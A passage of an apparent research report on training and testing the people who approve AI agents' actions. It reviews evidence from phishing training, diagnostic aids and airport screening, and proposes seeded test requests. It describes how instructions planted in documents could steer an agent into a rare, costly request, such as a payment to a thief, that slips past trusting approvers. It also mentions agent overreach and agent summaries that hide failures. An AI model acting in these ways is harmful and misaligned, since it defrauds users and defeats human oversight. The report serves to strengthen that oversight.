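The formats that helped people most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People became more willing to agree with the AI but showed no sign of getting better at telling good advice from bad. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) cites work on "placebic" explanations, which suggests that explanations can persuade people without having any content.

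Studies disagree on how explanations affect experts, who can check them against what they know. Zewe reports that the doctors did best with a prediction alone. The 101 radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did best with step-by-step reasoning. It raised their accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI and by 7.2 points over seeing a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

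Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors. But their figures suggest that doctors who see the reasoning accept wrong diagnoses just as often. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw little or no explanation. The model was also right slightly more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, accepting a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time, though the model made its errors on different cases in each format.

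A small average gain can hide differences between people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing only the AI's predictions, but 20 of them got worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise that an AI system was biased. An explanation probably helps an approver only if it points to something they can check for themselves, such as a line in a contract.

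### When the system may be trying to deceive

In all these experiments, researchers placed the errors or they occurred by chance, so it made sense to rely on a good record. If an agent's last 1,000 requests were fine and its mistakes are accidents, the next request is probably fine too. This holds only if the next request resembles the earlier ones, and an attacker can make sure that it doesn't. Someone who has planted instructions in a document can leave 999 requests alone and change one. The agent's record is then 99.9% accurate but provides no evidence about the changed request.

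The dermatology figures show how an average can hide this. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average effect of its advice with a written explanation is

$$13.4p - 21.1(1 - p)$$

percentage points. At the experiment's 83.3%, that gives a gain of about 7.7 points, and the advice is worth having as long as the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. But on a case chosen to deceive, $p$ is zero. What remains is the loss of 21.1 points, however good the AI is on other days. An attacker could also write a more persuasive explanation than the ones in the experiment, which nobody had designed to mislead.

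An attacker can also choose the moment when an error will cost the most. One agent might make ten accidental $20 errors in 1,000 requests, while another makes only one error, a $50,000 payment to a thief. The second agent makes fewer errors but does 250 times as much damage. So the flight aid's break-even point of one misleading event in five doesn't apply to an agent that can move money.

People also check an agent's requests least after a long run of good ones. Dratsch and colleagues first gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. A compromised agent can build the same credibility by doing its ordinary work, even without planning to.

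The remedies become weaker too. Accountability gives approvers a reason to check, but no new evidence. A second reviewer who reads the same account can fall for the same lie. Checking against evidence that the attacker can't change, like the gauges in Skitka's simulator, still works. For a payment, that evidence might be the account number on a contract signed before the agent was involved.

Random checks also remain somewhat useful, because making a request look ordinary doesn't lower its chance of being checked. If an approver fully investigates a random tenth of requests, a planted request has a 10% chance of being investigated. That is poor protection for a $50,000 payment, so approvers should check more closely when an action could do more harm, even if the agent has never been wrong.

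## Does phishing training work?

Phishing training is the obvious model for training approvers. In the best trials it prevented few mistakes or none, although many smaller studies found larger benefits. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) describes the training's value as still a "hotly-debated topic".

Phishing training usually takes one of two forms. One is an annual course in which employees watch videos and answer quiz questions about security, often because a regulator or insurer requires it. The other is embedded training, which starts with a phishing simulation, a harmless imitation of a phishing message. Only employees who click the link see the lesson, a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid repeating it.

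### The UC San Diego Health trial

A trial published in 2025 tested both forms at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the responses of 19,789 employees, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. There were ten different messages, about things like a shared document, a traffic ticket or a new dress code. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, which determined what they saw if they clicked:

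| Group | Page shown after a click | Lessons finished | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An error message | None given | 13.8% |
| Generic static | Standard tips | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Generic interactive | Questions about a standard example | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Contextual static | Tips about the email they had clicked | 24.2% | 12.0% |
| Contextual interactive | Questions about the email they had clicked | 23.5% | 12.1% |

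The failure rates in the table give each of the ten messages equal weight. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for differences between messages and months, Ho and colleagues estimated that trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14%. The benefit is therefore probably real, but the message mattered far more. A fake password reset got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

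The 1.7-point difference probably understates how much a lesson helped the people who saw one, because the trained groups include employees who never clicked and so never saw a lesson. About 10% of all employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month, and 56% by the end of the eighth. If roughly a third of the later emails went to people who had already seen a lesson, the lessons would have cut those people's failure rate by about five points. But 1.7 points is the right figure for an employer, who cares about the total number of clicks.

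Some of the benefit may not have come from the content of the lessons. People in the control group who clicked saw an error message and may never have realised that the email was a test. Those who clicked in the other groups learned that they had failed a test, which could have made them more careful even if they read no further.

Many of them read no further. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, though script-blocking software may account for a few of these. More than three quarters lasted less than a minute, and people finished only 24% of lessons. They finished repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so they weren't getting tired of the training. Ho told the University of Chicago that employees see security as a secondary goal, so it isn't surprising that they try to get past the training.

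The mandatory annual course showed no benefit. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Because everyone had to take the course, the trial had no untrained group and can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months. If the course reduced clicking for a similarly short time, the recently trained employees should have clicked less than the others.

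### Does it help to finish an interactive lesson?

In the most encouraging result, people who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than people who received interactive lessons but didn't finish one. The lessons may work when people take them seriously, or people who choose to finish a security lesson may be more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues see some evidence for the first explanation. People who finished a static lesson did no better than those who abandoned one. If careful people were simply more likely to finish lessons, those who finished the static ones should have done better too.

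That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing meant different things in the two groups. People could finish a static lesson by scrolling down and clicking a button, but they had to answer every question to finish an interactive one. Finishing an interactive lesson could be a better sign that someone is careful. Fewer people also finished the interactive lessons, at least the generic version.

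Comparing the whole static and interactive groups is fairer, because random assignment put similar people in each. The failure rate averages 12.0% across the two interactive groups and 12.1% across the two static groups. However, so few people finished an interactive lesson that even a real 19% improvement among them would barely change their group's average. A future trial could settle whether finishing the lessons helps by requiring randomly chosen people to finish them.

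Requiring everyone to take training might not achieve much. Employees had to complete the annual course, and people can click through compulsory questions without thinking. People who finished several static lessons also had higher odds of failing later, about 18.5% higher for each lesson. This is probably partly because only people who keep failing get several lessons, although the researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures.

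### When training made people click more

An earlier trial had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half saw none.

Employees in the training half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (about 5.2%) in the other half. They also took dangerous actions more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155. The difference was clearest among people who failed repeatedly, which makes sense because employees saw the training page only after failing once.

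A questionnaire suggested one possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought the company had stopped a real attack. Similarly, some people in HAT-Lab trusted an agent more after seeing a security warning. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and their answers don't prove that feeling safe made them click more.

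It isn't clear why training slightly helped in San Diego and hurt here. Both static groups at UC San Diego Health did a little better than the control group, so the static format alone can't explain the harm. The two organisations also used different emails and counted different actions as failures. Either way, an employer has little reason to expect a large benefit from adding a page of tips.

Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on about 10% of the simulated emails, compared with 3.6% for those who saw a brief warning and 3.3% for a detailed one. But the company put warnings only on the simulated emails, so they were never false alarms. In ordinary use they would sometimes appear on harmless emails, and people might learn to ignore them.

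### The reminder or the lesson?

If people hardly read the lessons, any benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. They sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails each over six weeks. Some employees saw a lesson immediately after failing. Others at first got only an email the next morning, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

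Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of those who received neither a lesson nor a warning fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who received the lesson and 1.5% of those who received the warning. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content adds little. Delivering the lesson the next day seemed to work as well as delivering it at once, and a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email didn't improve people's behaviour.

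These percentages come from very few people, about ten in the first group, one in the second and two in the third. The company also copied the warning to the employee's manager, so fear of embarrassment could explain some of its effect. Still, the content of the lesson doesn't seem to have mattered much, because people who received it clicked on all three links more often than people who received only the warning (12.6% compared with 6.6%).

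### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis repeated the test with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Most of the employees took a course of videos and a quiz, some with interactive exercises as well. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% for untrained employees, and reported the email 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

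The company allowed a control group of only 462 people because most staff had to be trained on schedule. With a group that small, a rough 95% interval for the effect on clicks runs from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 1.7-point reduction in San Diego.

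Training may also have helped with the most convincing emails. In the researchers' model, its effect was about nine points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. But probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, and training had no overall benefit, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

People who fail one phishing simulation are more likely to fail the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed records of 17 campaigns at a university. Employees who had clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or habits, but the researchers estimate that the click and the lesson after it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

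Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the records don't isolate the lesson's effect, but they do suggest which lessons to prefer. The tendency to click again largely disappeared after lessons that appealed to emotion, used simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails. It grew slightly after lessons that marked up the warning signs in the email. It was also stronger when the next email used similar persuasion, which is discouraging because a lesson ought to help most with emails like the one it covered.

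### The evidence in favour

The case for embedded training began with PhishGuru, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 2000s. In slides summarising its early tests, the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory reports that people who received its lessons made better decisions than people who received ordinary security notices, and still remembered the lessons after seven days. *School of Phish*, a later study with 515 participants, found that after 28 days people still retained what they had learned.

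The laboratory also reports that PhishGuru didn't make people reject more legitimate messages. Most of the large field trials can't show whether training has this effect, because they measured only responses to phishing. If clicks fall, employees may have learned to recognise phishing, or they may have become warier of all email, as Omar was of all requests. PhishGuru's result suggests that it taught some skill at recognising phishing, at least for a while.

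Reviews that combine many studies are favourable too. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and expressed the effect of training in standard deviations:

| What the studies measured | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
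| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

An effect of 0.75 is fairly large. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move an average person ahead of about 77% of untrained people. But the effect is mostly on what people know and think. The studies don't establish how much behaviour changes, since the interval for the behaviour result includes a large benefit as well as a slight harm. Prümmer and colleagues go too far when they see in that result a "clear inability" of current training to change what people do.

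An earlier meta-analysis of 19 studies and 23,146 people found a medium-sized benefit from training against social engineering. According to Koning and Bullee's summary, about a third of the interventions had no effect or a negative one. Demanding activities such as games worked better than reading a page of text, and the effects faded slightly over time.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different outcomes. Someone can learn what a phishing email looks like, score well on a quiz and still click on one during a busy morning. Of the studies in the 2024 review, 48 measured outcomes such as knowledge or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. Some of those 33 relied on people's own reports of what they did.

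Whether training appears to work can also depend on which behaviour is measured. In the 2024 experiment by Lain and colleagues, people who saw only the lesson clicked on later phishing links about as often as people who saw nothing, but were less likely to go on to enter a password. A company that counted only clicks would have missed this benefit.

Training also has an advantage in laboratory studies that it rarely has at work, because volunteers have set time aside and expect to learn something. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, while the typical employee at UC San Diego Health spent ten seconds or less. Laboratory results show what people can learn under good conditions, but they don't predict what people will learn from a page that interrupts their work.

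The delay before the test may also matter, because a person who gets a similar test a few days after a lesson may still be on guard. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* cites earlier research suggesting that employees typically forget anti-phishing training after one to six months. But delay alone can't explain the field results, because the simulations in San Diego arrived about every month and the annual course showed no benefit even in its first 30 days.

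Without a control group, differences in the difficulty of the emails can outweigh any effect of training. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reports that organisations in Africa can cut their susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of consistent training. The figure comes from a report on 42 million simulations worldwide, according to *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026). But the figure compares organisations with their own past results, and a large sample doesn't correct for changes in the emails' difficulty. If UC San Diego Health had sent the vacation message first and the password message a year later, its click rate would have fallen by 94% even if employees had learned nothing.

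A fall in failure rates from before training to after it could mean that staff improved or that the tests got easier, though this doesn't show that KnowBe4's customers chose easier emails. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) ran a more careful experiment with about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution, and failure rates fell there too. But Ho and colleagues point out that this experiment also lacked a true control group. Employees were more likely to respond to personalised emails, so changes in the wording could affect the trend.

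The difficulty of test emails matters even more now that attackers can personalise phishing cheaply. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a language model had tailored to each recipient drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) suggests including such emails in training. An organisation that tests only with crude emails may get reassuring results but learn little about how its staff would handle the attacks it faces.

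The larger randomised trials deserve more weight than the favourable studies in judging what an ordinary workplace programme achieves, because they measured behaviour at work and compared people who received the same emails. But they mostly tested cheap, brief training. A live instructor who discusses each person's mistakes might do much better, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, but would cost much more.

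### Reporting suspicious messages

Training may do more good by getting people to report phishing than by stopping every click. An organisation with 1,000 employees can't expect all of them to recognise an attack, but it needs only one to raise the alarm before the others click.

Lain and colleagues tested this in the 15-month study by adding a report button to the company's email program. Employees kept using the button throughout, with no sign of tiring of it. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

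Employees' reports were right 68% of the time, or 79% if ordinary spam counts as a correct report. Software handled most of them, so IT staff examined only about one or two emails a day for some 21,000 employees. In the last five months, the reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns.

People who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email went on to report more than the comparison group. However, everyone who received it had correctly reported at least one malicious email, while the comparison group included people who had only reported legitimate ones. Such confirmation probably encourages reporting, but some of the gap may reflect who was in each group.

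Fast reporting also has limits. At the financial technology company, 17 simulated campaigns drew both reports and clicks, and the first report came before the first click in only about half of them. An early report protects colleagues only if someone can act on it, for example by deleting the email from everyone's inbox.

Approvers could help one another in a similar way. A poisoned web page or shared document might redirect many people's agents, and one approver's report could lead the organisation to block it. But if approvers refuse a request without reporting it, nobody else learns about the attack. Reporting would do little against overreach that arises in a single task, because there may be no other approver to warn.

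### What carries over to approvers

Nobody in these trials was approving an agent's actions, so any conclusion about approvers is an inference. The basic rates are also hard to compare, because many of the people who didn't click on a phishing email never opened it. In the university campaigns, people clicked on 12.5% of emails and opened only about 35% of those the system could track, which suggests that roughly a third of those who opened an email clicked. Approvers usually have to answer a request before the agent can continue, so ignoring messages protects them less.

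Much of what phishing lessons teach won't transfer to approvers, because the lessons focus on spotting unfamiliar senders and odd links, but an approver's requests come from an agent they chose. Approvers would need to learn to compare the action with the original task and to find out what the action will do. Phishing trials provide almost no evidence about how well people learn these skills.

Approvers get far more practice than employees in phishing training. An employee in San Diego received eight simulated emails in eight months, while someone who answers 50 requests a day makes eight decisions in little more than an hour. Trainers could therefore place reminders much closer to the next real decision, which should help if training works by reminding people. But people who notice a message once a month may start closing it without reading it if it appears every day.

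Immediate feedback alone may not help approvers much, because embedded phishing training already provides it and has small effects. In the 2024 experiment, a lesson the next morning seemed to work as well as an immediate one. Software could tell approvers within a second that they had just approved a seeded request. This feedback might be more useful than phishing training because it can come more often and cover harmless requests too, so that approvers learn when they refuse too much. They would often still get no feedback on real requests, since nobody may know for weeks whether the action was harmful.

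Trainers should also make sure people don't mistake a seeded request for a real attack that the software stopped. If approvers think the system catches dangerous commands for them, they have less reason to read the next request. The message after a seeded request could tell them that it was a test and that a real attack would have gone through.

Approvers may also have fewer chances to recover from a mistake. In the 15-month study, about a quarter of clicks on phishing emails led to no further dangerous action, so some people probably became suspicious when they saw the fake website. An approved command can run immediately, leaving the approver no time to reconsider.

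If training reduced an approver's odds of missing a harmful request by the same 9.5% as in San Diego, the catch rate would rise from the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved to about 14.8%. The true effect on approvers could be much larger, since they have more room to improve and a trainer could design lessons for their work. But an organisation that only copied its phishing programme would have little reason to expect a larger effect.

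## How should approvers be trained and tested?

Nobody appears to have published a trial that trains people to judge AI agents' approval requests and then measures their later decisions. In the closest experiments on approval, Hossain and colleagues instead changed what the screen showed, and Yan changed the rules for which actions needed approval. Advice on training approvers therefore has to rest on research about other jobs.

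*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a course in resisting AI systems' errors. Komissarov argues that hearing about an AI system's failures isn't enough, and that people need to experience them under a teacher's guidance. Students practise deciding whether to accept an output, verify it or take it to a human expert. Komissarov taught a version of the course to 57 programming students. One of them let an AI system design a whole application, saw it fail in a live demonstration, and afterwards designed the structure personally and wrote tests for the AI's code. But the course had no control group and no validated measure of how well students judged when to trust AI. Komissarov calls the paper theory-building, and its evidence is anecdotal. The paper's central claim, that being fooled teaches people more than a warning does, has better support from older experiments.

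### Training with failures

Psychologists in Berlin tested the claim with a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid reports faults, diagnoses them and recommends repairs. The operator can check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid. All heard that it could fail and that they should check it. About half also saw it miss two of the ten faults in their training, and the experimenter then told them how many faults they had found themselves.

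The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. These percentages fit eight of ten students and two of eleven, so the groups were small, but the gap is large. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

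Seeing the aid miss faults didn't prepare students for a wrong diagnosis. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen missed faults watched more closely for them, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look harder for faults the aid had failed to report.

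This is probably the most useful finding for approvers in the research on automation. Someone who has practised refusing dangerous commands may be no better at noticing that an agent's summary leaves out a failure, so a course would have to include an example of each kind of problem it is meant to prevent.

Practice with the right kind of failure can help people catch later failures, at least for a few hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones (20.4%). Trust in the aid fell after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students didn't check less as their trust returned. Over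 two hours, they looked at 97.4% of the information they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others.

Two hours is short, though, and the early failure came in the same session as the final test. The students had also practised diagnosing faults by hand and passed a test to take part, which few approvers will have done. Neither paper reports how often students overruled correct diagnoses, so they may have improved partly by becoming more suspicious of all diagnoses.

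Opening the right evidence isn't always enough either. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at everything that would have exposed it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. An approver might similarly open an attachment, glance at it and approve the action. Deciding what the attachment should contain before opening it might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

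Parasuraman and Manzey's review was pessimistic about both training and instructions. Its pessimism about instructions seems right, because every student in the two Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, had received a warning and many made the error anyway. The results seem to conflict with its pessimism about training, but experience of failures only reduced the errors and did not eliminate them.

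### Artificial threats at airports

Threat image projection, which many airports use to test screeners during real work, is the closest existing model for seeded requests. It adds an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

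*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past them. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores do reflect real ability. But they also overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the projected items than the 79% they found in the covert tests.

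The analysis can't show whether the projections made anyone better at the job, because every screener saw them. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had only become familiar with the pictures.

There is some evidence that practice with frequent threats helps people catch rare ones later. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study in which screeners found threats more reliably in a set of bags that contained many of them, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. The effect may not last long, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which a similar improvement faded over a few dozen searches.

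To keep the effect going, the researchers in that study mixed in artificial targets throughout the task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read every image. In the first experiment, people searched for longer before deciding that nothing was there when artificial targets were included (22.8 seconds compared with 13.5). In the second, which used more realistic images, artificial targets led people to find more of the real targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (the ability to tell images with targets from those without). In earlier studies, bursts of frequent targets improved sensitivity among cervical cancer screeners and airport screeners, but not in a laboratory experiment.

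Copying that design at work would be impractical. Raising the share of targets from 4% to 44% takes about 71 artificial targets for every 100 real images, so someone with 50 approval requests a day would have to answer about 36 artificial ones as well. A practice session can include that many harmful examples.

The appearance of the artificial targets also matters. In research cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who often found one kind of tool got better at finding a rare tool, but often finding a water bottle didn't help people find a rare gun. Similarly, the Illinois News Bureau reports that sixteen volunteers trained to spot knives in X-rayed luggage got better at it, but not for knives of other sizes. Seeded requests to delete the wrong folder may therefore do little to keep people alert to a leak of customer data.

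A possible way around this is to teach people what harmless things look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and practised without any threats. Across four experiments, they could then search effectively for threats. An approver could similarly learn which files, tools and recipients a routine task needs, so that anything else stands out. This could help with harms the trainer never thought of, but it wouldn't expose the leaking report.csv, which looked normal.

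### Inoculation against manipulation

Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example and a rebuttal. Researchers have mostly used it against misinformation. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how long the effect lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people.

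In one experiment, people read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change before seeing a misleading petition. The benefit was about 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who reread the message on about the eighth day, the benefit after 29 days was 0.48, which was not significantly different from the benefit of one reading. *Bad News*, a game in which players practise spreading misinformation, had an effect of 0.78 immediately and 0.24 after nine days, when it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of short videos could also last a month. How much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt, which suggests that refreshers for approvers should make people recall the lesson, not just remind them that attacks are serious.

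Testing people may itself help them remember what they learned. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier study in which the benefits of a misinformation game wore off within two months but lasted three months when researchers tested the players repeatedly.

However, inoculation may teach suspicion more than judgement. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report four replications in which the game reduced belief in true posts as much or nearly as much as belief in false ones. By contrast, *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two large experiments in which players got better at telling manipulative posts from others, although belief in real news fell with some sets of headlines and rose with another. Part of the dispute is about statistics, because comparing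 average ratings mixes skill with general scepticism. Analyses that separate the two mostly find a change in scepticism.

*Re-examining the bad news game* lists one experiment, with 2,558 people, in which some players also did exercises with feedback. These players improved by only 0.06 standard deviations at telling true headlines from false ones, but their general scepticism rose less than half as much as that of people who only played the game. Though the gain in skill was tiny, the experiment is still a reason to give approvers feedback on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

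### A proposed programme

A programme for approvers could combine these findings. What follows is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. It begins with a routine for judging a request:

1. Reread your own instruction and decide whether it calls for this action.
2. Check the recipient or target, the amount of money or data involved, and whether anyone can undo the action.
3. If your decision depends on something the agent has claimed, check it in a place the agent can't change.
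4. If you still have doubts, refuse the request or leave it waiting.

Approvers use the second step to decide how much effort to put into the third. A command that creates a temporary file needs only a glance, while a payment to a new account justifies a phone call. The fourth step works only if managers never punish an honest refusal that turns out to be unnecessary, even if it delayed the work.

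Approvers would then practise for about an hour on perhaps 40 requests, ten of them harmful. They should try some before learning the routine, so that most get fooled at least once. The harmful requests should cover different failures, such as an openly described action that nobody asked for, a summary that contradicts the software's record, and an attachment with the wrong contents. Some harmless requests should look alarming, such as deleting a folder at the user's request. In a few cases the screen should lack the evidence needed to decide, and the right answer would be to hold the request until someone supplies it.

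After every answer, the software would show whether it was right and which piece of evidence determined the correct answer. The trainer should also explain that harmful requests are far rarer at work than in the exercise. Short refreshers with new examples could follow a week and a month later.

Next, approvers would get seeded requests during their ordinary work. The software would briefly hold back a real request and show a seeded one instead. Nothing would run, whatever the approver answered, and the agent would get no information about the test, since a refusal could change what it does next. Immediately after answering, the approver would see that the request was a test, what gave it away, and that a real request like it would have gone through if approved. The real request would then appear for a separate decision, as airport screeners look at the bag again after a test.

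One seeded request a week seems a reasonable start. For someone who answers 50 requests a day, that's about one in 250. At the 2.9% rate of the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the same person would see about three every two days. A weekly test is probably too rare to change how common harmful requests seem, so it would mainly refresh people's memory and measure their performance.

### How to score it

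The catch rate comes from the seeded requests. The false refusal rate is harder to measure because people also refuse harmless requests for good reasons. Similarly, Buser and colleagues couldn't count false alarms in the airport data because screeners reject many bags over things like large bottles of liquid. Approval software could ask for one extra click after a refusal, to say whether the action seemed unsafe, went beyond the task or just wasn't the approach the person wanted. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so the share that people refuse as unsafe or beyond the task will be close to the false refusal rate. A reviewer can check a sample of these refusals.

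Sensitivity combines the two rates. Suppose that a course raises the catch rate from 14% to 25%:

| | Before training | Same false refusals | More false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| False refusal rate | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.88 |

If false refusals stay at 3%, people have become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but if they double to 6%, people have mostly become more willing to refuse. The extra refusals might still be worthwhile. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, they would stop 0.11 more harmful actions and delay about 30 more harmless ones per 1,000 requests, which is worthwhile if a harmful approval does at least 270 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The $d'$ values also depend on how obvious the seeded requests are, so they are comparable only between people who faced equally difficult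 requests.

Decision time shows how much extra time the improvement takes. Spending five more seconds on each of 50 requests a day adds about four minutes. Very short times suggest that someone isn't reading, but taking longer doesn't mean they are reading well. A training trial could measure decision time along with workload, understanding and whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues did.

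Scoring individuals reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score reached a reliability of 0.7 after roughly 100 projections, meaning that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections. At one seeded request a week, an approver would need about two years to reach 100. Approvers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer tests would be enough. Even so, scoring teams makes more sense for most organisations.

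Completion rates are easy to collect and may help an organisation show that it met a duty to train people, but they are a poor guide to later decisions, as the annual phishing course in San Diego showed. Self-reported caution is no better. In HAT-Lab, participants' reports of their own checking didn't predict who would notice an attack. Komissarov also argues for judging a course by whether it changes people's decisions about when to trust AI.

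### How many people a trial would need

The simplest trial would randomly assign people to training or no training and later send each person one seeded request. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the catch rates without and with training, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless course would appear to make a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For an increase from 14% to 25%, the formula gives

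$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1204 + 0.1875)}{0.11^2} \approx 200$$

Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 14% to 16% would take about 5,000 people in each group. If training helped approvers only as much as it helped employees in San Diego, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 14.8%, and each group would need roughly 13,000 people. A company with 300 approvers could detect the effect of a very good course but would learn almost nothing about a mediocre one.

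Sending each person more seeded requests helps, but less than it might seem to, because careful people tend to be careful every time. With ten requests each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, detecting the rise from 14% to 25% would take about 56 people per group, rather than the 20 needed if the answers were independent. Feedback on each test also teaches people, so only the first answer measures the effect of the course alone.

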